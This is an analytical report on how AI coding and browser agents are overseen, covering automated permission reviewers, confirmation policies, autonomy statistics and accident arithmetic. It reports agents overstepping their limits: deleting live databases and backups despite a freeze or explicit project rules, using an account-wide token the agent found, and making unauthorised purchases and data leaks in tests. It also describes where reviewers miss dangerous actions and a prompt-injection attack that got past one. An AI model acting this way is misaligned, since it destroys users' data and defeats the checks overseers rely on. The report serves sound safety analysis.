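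| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98% for confirming financial transactions in the July test, but here it produced unauthorised transactions at a rate of 7.4%, even with the policy. The two figures may have different denominators, but they most likely differ because the tasks here were harder. An agent that misreads an ambiguous instruction may treat a purchase as already approved and not ask for confirmation. Recall measured on clear-cut cases therefore shouldn't be used to estimate recall on confusing ones.

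The policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate but made little difference to GPT-6 Astra's, which was already low. OpenAI doesn't report how often either model asked for confirmation. If confirmations per task fall because a newer model proposes fewer unauthorised actions, users become safer. Evaluators can recognise this only by counting unwanted outcomes as well as confirmations.

The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths, but cut its data leaks and unauthorised messages by only a little over a third. GPT-6 Astra's data leaks did not fall. Models can probably detect a checkout page more easily than private information in an attachment.

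### Dots and their purchases

GPT-6 Astra also runs OpenAI's dots, which launched in September 2026. Dots take on recurring work and can follow up by email or text message without a new request. OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for them. It found severe unwanted behaviour in 0.84% of cases when it tested dots on a harder selection of the workplace tests, slightly less than when the same model ran in Codex. That figure can't be compared with the 3.0% above, because it covers different tasks and only severe outcomes.

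Before launch, testers who tried to break dots found weaknesses in how the dots asked for approval and handled sensitive information. OpenAI revised the policy and retested it, including with dots that users had told never to ask permission. The changes fixed the problems in the cases tested.

OpenAI added a check for purchases that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a payment system that requires a security check for every purchase and never gives the agent the card details. Users review the items and the total, choose a card, and approve with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

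The missed-confirmation rate for Wallet payments should therefore be close to zero by design. Analysts still need to count purchases outside Wallet, for instance if a dot signs in to a shop that already holds the user's card. Unlike a click, a fingerprint proves that the user was present, but someone can scan a finger without reading the total. OpenAI expects users to delegate more of their purchases over time. If it lets them approve a monthly budget instead of each order, the number of approvals will fall sharply, and analysts will need to record how much money each approval covered.

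It is also unclear how long an approval lasts when an agent runs for a long time. OpenAI gave dots an initial task, several related tasks and a final task, often changing what the dot was allowed to do without telling it directly. OpenAI flagged moderate breaches, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten. It found no severe breaches. In a separate test where conditions changed partway through a single task, dots responded correctly in all 17 cases in which the change in permission was explicit. Users who withdraw permission should therefore say so explicitly, and a log should link each final action to the approval it relied on and record that approval's age.

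### Automated reviewers outside coding

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that the automated reviewer that is already the default in Claude Code would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week. Users of these apps will therefore answer fewer prompts.

Anthropic tested the reviewer before the change, but the 89% catch rate it published comes from coding commands. A reviewer that recognises a command to delete a database may be worse at judging whether the user wanted to accept a meeting or reply to a landlord.

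The same announcement reports tests of prompt injection, an attack in which a web page or file contains instructions to the agent that the user never intended. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, some of them in a browser operated through screenshots. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models with the automated reviewer on.

This result is little evidence about the reviewer, because only about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded even with permission prompts bypassed and no additional safeguards. The test was more informative for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with the automated reviewer. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both companies' models, so the figures don't include protections built into the companies' browser products. They also concern attacks, while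 the errors OpenAI found in Operator were ordinary mistakes.

OpenAI tested how often the reviewer for dots approved actions it should have rejected, and how often it rejected actions it should have approved. To measure the first, OpenAI took real tasks employees had given dots and altered each one so that one action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the sentence giving the user's permission. It made 30 such cases for each of six categories, including spending money and sending messages, and measured how many the reviewer rejected. To measure the second, it replayed 5,000 unaltered requests and measured how many the reviewer rejected.

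The reviewer performed somewhat worse when it was unclear what the user had authorised, and those are also the cases where a person's answer would help most. Each category had 30 cases, so one extra miss lowers its catch rate by more than three percentage points. The refusal rate on ordinary requests may slightly overstate the false-alarm rate, because a few of the 5,000 requests may have deserved refusal. Other companies could still copy the design, since it tests the reviewer on realistic work.

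### What carries over from coding agents

Approval rates, decider shares, response times and planted tests work for browser and computer-use agents much as they do for coding agents. In a planted test, however, the false detail must match what the user can see on the page. For example, a tester could show a confirmation with the wrong recipient while the harness withholds the real message.

Tool calls are a poor unit for measuring oversight of these agents because each click or keystroke may count as one. If a restaurant redesigns its site so that a booking takes 100 tool calls instead of 50, confirmations per tool call halve even though the user still confirms the booking. The share of final actions, such as bookings, that the user confirmed is a better measure because the redesign does not change it.

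A sandbox is also less useful as a boundary for these agents. A coding agent can do most of its work inside one, but a purchase or a message has to leave the user's computer to have any effect.

Of the forms of human oversight, review after the action loses the most value when an agent sends messages instead of writing code. A programmer can test an agent's code and restore the earlier version if the tests fail, but nobody can test a message on its recipient or take it back once the recipient has read it. The closest equivalent to testing is having the user read a draft before the agent sends it.

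## How unattended operation of coding agents changed in 2025 and 2026

Coding agents worked for longer and asked people for fewer decisions in 2026 than in 2025. The evidence comes from several short data series that use different definitions, and none covers both years. In late 2025, the longest turns got longer, and experienced users approved fewer actions individually. During 2026, five widely used coding agents gained an automated reviewer that can answer permission prompts in the user's place, and two of them made it a default.

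### Longer turns in late 2025

The best-known series comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy. It tracks the 99.9th percentile of turn duration in interactive Claude Code sessions, as a seven-day average. That percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes after mid-January.

The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable, so the growth came from roughly the longest 1% of turns. The series shows that some people gave Claude Code longer jobs, but it doesn't measure how long Claude Code ran without a human decision, because these turns can include approvals.

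Anthropic suggests two reasons for the fall after mid-January. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to narrower work tasks. The newsletter Latent Space describes the same chart as a dip followed by a rebound when Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4.6.

### Fewer approvals and interventions

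In the same study, users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as growing trust, but notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some users may have taken time to configure it.

The rise may also overstate how much any one person changed. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted fewer approval prompts from the beginning.

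Anthropic's own staff also intervened less often, with average interventions per session falling from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, although Claude judged which tasks were hard and which succeeded. The higher success rate makes it less likely that staff had just stopped correcting bad work. But it covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure appears to cover all sessions, so most of the fall could have come from easier work. Staff may also have started using shorter sessions, which would lower the number of interventions per session even if they intervened just as often per action.

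Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average, or roughly 100 human prompts per 1,000 actions. Some prompts led to more than 100 actions.

The number of actions per turn depended on who made the decisions. Claude took about eight when the user made more than 80% of the decisions about execution, such as which files to change, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the decisions about planning, such as which approach to take. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The average of ten actions combines all seven months, so it doesn't show whether people sent fewer prompts per action over time.

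### How automated reviewers replaced prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users in manual mode couldn't start a large task and walk away, and that some turned off permission checks. Anthropic introduced an automated reviewer as a safer alternative, and other companies released similar features over the following months.

| Date in 2026 | Product | Change | Who got the reviewer without choosing it |
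|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Code | Research preview on the Team plan | Nobody |
| April | Codex | Release | Nobody |
| June | Cursor | Release | New users |
| August 14 | Claude Code | Default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans | People on those plans with no other default set |
| October 26 | GitHub Copilot | General release | Nobody, unless an administrator made it the default |
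| November 10 | Kiro | Release, off by default | Nobody |
| By early December | Claude Code | Default in the terminal and VS Code on all plans, from version 2.1.283 | People on those versions with no other default set |

In August, Anthropic left the reviewer off by default for Enterprise customers and for people who used Claude Code through its API, to give administrators time to review the change. By early December, Anthropic's documentation listed the reviewer as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions, regardless of plan. On versions before 2.1.283, it is the starting mode only on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Two companies may therefore start in different modes because one updates Claude Code more slowly.

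An automated reviewer can add a check where no person was approving actions. Before the August change, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts bypassed, so users who switched from that mode to the reviewer gained a check. *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands* (Rojas, 2026) reports that turning on the reviewer in GitHub's unattended workflows overrides an option that allows every tool. The number of human decisions stays at zero, but a model now checks the agent's requests.

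The release dates also don't show how many people used each reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI reported on April 30 that sessions with the automated reviewer already used most of the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) in the Codex desktop app. Long jobs use more tokens, so these may still have been a minority of sessions.

### Run lengths after February 2026

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* gives newer turn lengths, from Claude Code activity records through late April 2026. The table compares them with Anthropic's series and with the turns that Baumann and colleagues collected from open-source developers.

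| Turns measured | Period | Median | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All interactive Claude Code use | Late September 2025 | About 45 seconds | Under 25 minutes |
| All interactive Claude Code use | Early January 2026 | About 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes |
| All interactive Claude Code use | Mid-February 2026 | About 45 seconds | About 42 minutes |
| Open-source developers who shared their logs | To September 2026 | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
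| Claude Code users in Jellyfish's data | Spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

The 94-minute figure does not show that the longest turns doubled between February and April, because Jellyfish Research did not separate interactive sessions from scripted ones, which Anthropic excluded. Jellyfish's data may also come from companies with unusual work. Jellyfish counts turns in whole minutes and adds one, so a turn of a few seconds counts as a minute.

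Some of the longest turns involved little work. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated builds and tests to finish, and another just checked on something every ten minutes.

Jellyfish Research also classified 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns as having low supervision, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile for length. Low supervision meant that a person was active for no more than 30% of the turn. Much of this gap follows from the definition, because one minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute one. A person could be active for 28 minutes of the longer turn and it would still count as low supervision. The measure also appears to depend on typing, so a person who silently watched the whole turn would count as absent.

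Figures from OpenAI show rapid growth in total agent time. Johnston and colleagues found that daily Codex time for OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile grew by nearly 88% between April 7 and June 2026, to about 71 agent-hours, which implies about 38 in April. Outside OpenAI, the 99th percentile grew by roughly 25% for users on business accounts and about 50% for those on personal accounts. Agent-hours add up the time of agents running in parallel, so the totals could have grown without any single run becoming longer.

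The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, before June, agents in the company's research organisation ran for less time in total than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not how much useful work they produced, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the figure as more than three days of research output per human day.

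The ratio limits how closely people could have supervised the agents. In August, each eight-hour human workday corresponded to about 25 agent-hours, so even researchers who did nothing but supervise could have given each agent-hour only 19 minutes of undivided attention on average. Before June, the same calculation gives more than an hour. Actual attention was presumably much lower in both periods, because researchers also had other work.

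The longest runs that developers describe are usually demonstrations. *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes a run in which Codex worked for about 25 hours without interruption to build a design program from an empty project. Choi gave Codex full access to the computer and prepared files with the specification, a plan divided into milestones and instructions to run checks after each milestone. Codex also kept a log so that Choi could leave for hours and still follow what had happened. Choi calls the run "an experiment, not a production rollout" and says the program was not ready for real use. The run shows that 25 hours was possible in February 2026 under these conditions, but a single selected run can't show how often such runs succeed or how often people start them.

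### Research tasks finished without help

OpenAI has also published *Research acceleration* (2026), a series on how often its agents finish research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimates from the November instalment.

| Time a person would need | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
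|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The percentages combine two things that matter separately for oversight:

share finished unaided = success rate × share of successes without an intervention

If agents succeed at 46% of tasks and people help with half of those successes, agents finish 23% of tasks unaided. That share doubles if the success rate rises to 92% and people still help with half of the successes, or if the success rate stays at 46% and people never need to help. Agents solve twice as many tasks in the first case and the same number with less supervision in the second.

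OpenAI's September figures suggest that people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. These results come from an AI classifier and leave out tasks whose outcome it couldn't determine.

The share of tasks that agents finish unaided also depends on the type of task. From August 1 to October 18, agents finished an estimated 79% of tasks unaided when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing code for running models. If a team had only these two kinds of task and monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of the total, the overall share finished unaided would rise from about 36% to 57%, even if the agents got no better at either.

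This could have affected the real series, because OpenAI found that researchers' use of agents to monitor runs grew a lot between January and August. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, and OpenAI used an updated method for the comparison. The rise is large enough that better agents probably account for part of it, but the published totals don't show how much.

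### Why agents ran for longer

Anthropic argues that better models can't fully explain the longer turns in late 2025, because turn length rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. It suggests that experienced users came to trust Claude Code more and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product itself improved. It concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, which it calls a deployment overhang.

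However, a better model could produce a smooth rise if people took weeks to adopt it and learn what it could do. Jellyfish Research suggests that users need time to explore a new model before they give it longer tasks. Capability and trust would then both contribute to the rise, and the shape of the curve wouldn't show how much each contributed.

The series is also weak evidence for a general claim. It covers about three months of one product, which leaves few model releases to compare, and it depends on the longest 0.1% of turns, which can be affected by changes in who uses the product. For example, suppose one in every 200 turns by heavy users lasts more than 45 minutes, and nobody else's do. If heavy users make 10% of all turns, one turn in 2,000 is that long. If they make 20%, one in 1,000 is, and the 99.9th percentile reaches 45 minutes even though nobody has started giving the agent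 longer tasks.

Later data fit the smooth pattern less well. Latent Space links the rebound in February to Opus 4.6. In Jellyfish Research's data, the 99.9th percentile for the next model, Opus 4.7, rose above 150 minutes soon after people began using it, then settled near 90 minutes, within the 70 to 100 minute range for Opus 4.6. The spike is weak evidence that Opus 4.7 made long runs more common, because early users of a new model are often enthusiasts and a high percentile based on few turns can vary a lot. But it shows that model releases can coincide with sudden changes.

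Changes in the users and their work could also have affected the averages. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. The share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. If agents take more actions per turn in the kinds of work that grew, the average would rise even without a change in how people supervised each kind.

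In the same study, each prompt led to about 12 actions when the user seemed to be an expert in the task and about five when the user seemed to be a novice, a difference of about 140%. After adjustment for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each of the four steps from novice to expert added about 9%, or about 41% in total. Most of the original gap therefore reflects other differences between the sessions.

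Changed defaults are probably the main reason permission prompts became less common during 2026. A person who updated Claude Code or started using Cursor could go from answering prompts to answering almost none without deciding to trust the agent more. Administrators can also set the default for a whole organization. According to Anthropic, the healthcare company Garner Health made the automated reviewer the default for all 550 of its employees. Trust still plays some part, since users can switch back to manual approval and many had already chosen to turn prompts off.

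The August change offers a way to test this. Sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans switched to the automated reviewer on August 14, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. If prompts fell sharply on Pro, Max and Team in the following weeks but hardly changed for Enterprise customers, the default would be the likely cause, because a better model would have reached both groups. Anthropic has the data to make this comparison, though it would be imperfect because Enterprise administrators could enable the reviewer themselves.

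### Figures that nobody publishes

No developer regularly publishes the number of human decisions per 1,000 agent actions, so outsiders can't tell how much the new defaults reduced human oversight, or whether people used the time they saved to read the finished work more carefully. Anthropic has not continued its turn-duration series past February 2026, and the August change would make newer figures harder to interpret. Turns now include less waiting for approval, which shortens them, but people may also give the agent larger tasks because it stops less often, which would lengthen them.

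Nobody has published data that follow the same users over time, so the rise in auto-approval could reflect differences between users rather than changes in their habits. Developers also don't report run lengths separately for each permission mode, so a two-hour run with an automated reviewer counts the same in any published percentile as one with all checks off, although the risks are very different.

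Most published figures also leave out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. If companies move routine jobs from interactive sessions to scheduled agents, these figures could show stable supervision even as a growing share of all agent actions happens with nobody present.

It is also unclear how often people disagree with the reviewers that now decide for them. Rojas notes that GitHub does not publish the rules its reviewer uses to decide which requests are safe, or how often a person later overrides the reviewer's decisions. Gomes and McPeak report how often Cursor's reviewer interrupts users, but not how often users would have refused something it allowed.

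## When fewer human checks mean more accidents

An accident needs an agent that proposes something harmful and a check that fails to stop it. The expected number of accidents is therefore a product:

harmful actions that run = actions × share that are dangerous × share of those not caught

Most dangerous actions come from overeager agents, which take initiative that the user did not intend. Anthropic's internal log of such cases includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of shared code, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that tried to change the structure of a live database.

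If the share of dangerous actions stays the same, a falling oversight ratio leads to more accidents only if it lowers the catch rate or comes with more activity, because the ratio itself is not in the formula.

### Catch rates and activity

In Anthropic's study of paid testers, people caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and the automated reviewer caught 89.0%. Suppose ten of every 100,000 actions are dangerous, an invented rate that does not affect the comparison between the two kinds of check.

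| Check | Actions | Dangerous actions | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | 100,000 | 10 | 8.6 |
| Automated reviewer | 100,000 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Automated reviewer | 1,000,000 | 100 | 11 |
| Prompts off | 100,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Prompts off | 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 |

Replacing the person with the reviewer eliminates almost all human decisions and prevents seven or eight accidents. If the agents then do ten times as much, there are more accidents than before. There are as many accidents as before when the agents do about eight times as much, which is the human miss rate divided by the reviewer's (86.4% ÷ 11.0%).

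Activity grows when approval prompts disappear, but the evidence so far points to less than an eightfold increase. Kai, an engineer, told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions in parallel with the automated reviewer on and checks in when he needs to. If he previously ran one, four times the activity gives 4.4 uncaught actions, about half the number under manual approval. Anthropic reports that users of the reviewer on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. This figure doesn't reliably show how much the number of actions grew, because one pull request can take ten tool calls or a thousand, and busier developers may have adopted the reviewer first.

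In this table, turning prompts off raises the number of accidents by only 16%, from 8.6 to 10, because the testers caught so few of the dangerous actions. But the testers were working on projects that weren't their own. If developers catch three times as many on their own projects, only 5.9 of the ten dangerous actions get past them, and turning prompts off raises accidents by about 70%. The growth that would cancel the reviewer's advantage also falls, from about eightfold to just over fivefold.

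A catch rate also applies only to actions that a person is asked to approve. If a developer's saved rules let half of the dangerous actions run without a prompt, a person who catches 13.6% of the rest stops less than 7% of all dangerous actions. Oversight can therefore weaken even if people review each remaining prompt as carefully as before.

The share of dangerous actions may change too. Someone who no longer sees prompts may give the agent riskier work or wider access, while a better model may propose fewer bad commands. A team that tracks only its catch rate would miss both changes.

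### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared manual approval with the automated reviewer in real use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was, and again from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a fully reversible change in the user's workspace, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company.

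Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% included harm of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the automated reviewer. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the safety systems flag sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and the systems flag 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the automated-review ones. About six manual sessions and seven automated-review sessions would then involve serious harm. The rates of serious harm per session would be equal if automated-review sessions were 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. They might be, if they run longer and contain more to flag. But longer sessions also contain more actions, so automated review would look better per action than per session.

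Users chose their own mode, which probably favoured the reviewer. Kai switches back to manual approval for work that affects other teams, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If many users do the same, manual sessions include more of the work that could cause severe harm. A person who approves every change to a customer database can have more serious accidents than someone who lets an agent work without approval on a hobby project, despite being far more careful.

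The grading could have shifted the result in either direction. The grader was a model from the same company as the reviewer and may miss the same dangers, which would hide some harm in the automated sessions. The grader also had to decide what counts as an explicit request. If it sometimes counted a click on "allow" as one, it undercounted unwanted harm in the manual sessions.

Anthropic does not give the number of sessions. The gap could easily be due to chance if each group had 100 sessions, but almost certainly not if each had 500. The comparison is consistent with the tester study, but it can't show how much of the difference the reviewer caused. Randomly assigning users to a mode and counting serious accidents per 100,000 actions would measure the reviewer's effect much better.

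### Three accidents with coding agents

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose platform lets people build software by describing it. The agent deleted a live company database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. The agent was evidently still able to make them.

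A permission prompt would probably have helped here. Lemkin expected no changes, so any request to alter the database would have stood out, even to someone who usually approves requests without much thought. Removing the agent's write access during the freeze would have been better, because it would not have relied on his attention.

The second accident happened at Amazon in December 2025, and people disagree about its cause. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times about a 13-hour interruption. They said engineers had let Amazon's Kiro agent make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without intervening.

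Amazon attributes the outage to user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

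Both explanations can be true. The role determined what the agent could delete, and the lack of a second check made a bad decision more likely to go ahead. According to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*, employees said that such changes would normally need a second person's approval, but that the engineers did not need it in this case. Another prompt to the same engineer might have achieved little, since the engineer had already decided to trust the agent. A colleague who read "delete and recreate the environment" in a plan for a live service would have been more likely to object. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

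The third accident, in April 2026, hit PocketOS, which makes booking management software for car rental companies. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system used for testing. It ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it on its own by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the live database and its latest backups. Information Age reports that the founder, Jeremy Crane, said on X that the deletion took nine seconds.

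PocketOS had written safety rules into the project's configuration, and the agent broke them. In Railway's own write-up of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent had found an access token on the user's computer that covered the whole Railway account. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website could reverse the deletion within 48 hours, but the agent sent its request directly to Railway's servers, which deleted volumes immediately. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests.

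Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Whether a confirmation would have prevented this deletion depends on what it displayed. The agent's request identified the volume by a long code and did not mention that it held live data. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and a developer who saw the same code could have made the same guess. A prompt that read "Delete the live customer database and its backups?" would be much harder to approve by mistake. The 48-hour delay protects the data even if nobody reads the prompt.

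Backups within the agent's reach also failed in March 2026, when Claude Code ran destructive commands during a server migration for the education site DataTalks.Club. The founder lost 2.5 years of data. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) lists manual review and checks on the backups among the missing safeguards.

Watching the agent and interrupting it would have prevented little of the damage at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports an even larger deletion in September 2026, when a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. That is more than 400 files a second, so someone who needed ten seconds to notice and react would have lost over 4,000. For fast actions, only a check beforehand or a way to undo the damage afterwards can help.

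Accidents can also happen when a person carries out every step. In an incident at Amazon's online store, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, according to Amazon. The tool took no action that an approval prompt could have stopped.

All of these cases became public because something went wrong, so they can't show how often human approval prevents accidents. Anthropic has published three examples from its own offices in which the automated reviewer stopped the agent. In one, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another, Claude tried to publish a report on a public site after an upload to an internal drive failed. These examples show that the reviewer can catch accidents of roughly the same kind as those at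 Amazon and PocketOS, though a company chooses such examples to show its product at its best.

### The 11% that gets through, and deliberate attacks

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that people who approve actions all day stop paying attention, and thinks the automated reviewer is better than constant prompts. But he pointed out in August 2026 that it still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.

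In the arithmetic above, that 11% is a large improvement on 86%, but it matters more if people respond to the reviewer by removing other protections. Someone who believes the reviewer catches everything may stop testing backups or give the agent access to live systems, and the 11% then affects more valuable targets. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes its reviewer as a convenience and "not a security boundary", and recommends that users who want strict control approve calls themselves.

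Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in content that the agent reads. The accident formula handles this badly because it treats dangerous actions as rare mistakes, whereas an attacker can keep producing them and choose those most likely to pass. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of success, 20 attempts would give at least one success about 90% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a reviewer that recognises one version of an attack may recognise the rest. But a catch rate measured on accidents is still not good evidence that the reviewer will stop attacks.

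None of the 720 attack attempts in the Trajectory Labs test succeeded against the Claude models with the reviewer on, but almost none succeeded without it either, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of them. Willison asked for more independent confirmation. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack that still worked in several of a small number of runs, Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Crosley argues that isolating the agent is the real protection.

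Willison likewise prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm. This limits the dangerous actions an agent can take, whether the cause is an attacker or an honest mistake. In the PocketOS case, Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project, and with one of those, the agent might not have been able to touch the live database. But an agent with no access to live systems can't do work that needs it.

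### When the agent and the reviewer make the same mistake

In most products, the model that reviews an action comes from the same company as the model that proposed it. If both misunderstand a request in the same way, the reviewer will approve the mistakes the agent is most likely to make. Planted tests can miss this problem because the dangerous command comes from the tester, not from the agent's own misunderstanding of a request.

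Tests on vague requests suggest that the problem is serious. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested Claude Code's reviewer on tasks that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission unclear. It missed 81% of the actions that exceeded those limits, compared with the 17% that Anthropic had reported for production traffic. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks in November on newer versions of Claude Code, Qwen Code and Codex, whose reviewers missed 54%, 80% and 93% of such actions, respectively.

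The next table shows what these miss rates would mean for ten dangerous actions. It assumes that people would still catch 13.6%.

| Reviewer's miss rate | Source of the rate | Not caught, out of ten | Growth in activity that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | Anthropic's planted commands | 1.1 | 7.8 times |
| 17% | Anthropic's production traffic | 1.7 | 5.1 times |
| 54% | Vague tasks, Claude Code, November | 5.4 | 1.6 times |
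| 81% | Vague tasks, Claude Code, April | 8.1 | 1.1 times |
| 93% | Vague tasks, Codex, November | 9.3 | No gain to cancel |

The bottom rows describe a worst case, since few ordinary requests are as ambiguous as those tested. Their figures are also imprecise. Only 24 of Claude Code's actions in the November test were out of scope, and when Yang and colleagues resubmitted those 24, the reviewer missed 10 one time and 16 another.

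The cause of the misses matters when choosing a reviewer. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments but didn't say that it should delete only the user's own. Neither the agent nor the reviewer knew this, so the agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well, and the reviewer approved.

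A stronger reviewer did not fix this. For Codex, the usual model missed 77 of 84 cases, and a stronger one from the same company missed 82. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict on the harder cases and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The stronger model also blocked far more legitimate actions. Across nine models that judged the same actions, even the best combination of model and settings missed 29%. A reviewer from a different company would therefore probably miss many of the same actions, because the errors come more from missing information than from similarities between models.

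A person at a permission prompt may have the missing information. The user in the example knew whose files they wanted to delete, while Anthropic's testers did not. But the user would still have to read the prompt, and a command that lists only file numbers doesn't show who owns them.

Stating the limits of the user's permission helped much more than changing the model. Yang and colleagues added one statement of these limits to each request. On the same recorded actions, the reviewers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the new statement, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 attempts.

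Those statements came from the test's answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Real users will forget some limits. Still, writing down whose files the agent may delete takes a few seconds and can prevent more harm than dozens of approvals. A count of human decisions per action doesn't include this step.

Tired people make correlated mistakes too. The testers caught fewer bad commands late in a session, so anyone can predict when a developer is least likely to notice one. People also tend to miss the same things the reviewer misses.

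The more important difference is how the accidents cluster. Suppose agents at 1,000 companies each propose the same kind of dangerous command in one week. If each company relies on a person who misses 86% of them, about 860 companies have an accident. If they all rely on one reviewer with an 11% chance of always missing that kind of command, the expected number is 110, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. The average is much lower with the shared reviewer, but the worst week is worse, which matters to insurers, cloud providers and anyone else who has to deal with all the accidents at once.

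A shared reviewer is also easier to improve than developers' attention, because a company can update it once for all its customers. After Apollo Research reported attacks that had succeeded, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. On a separate set of attacks, it then caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

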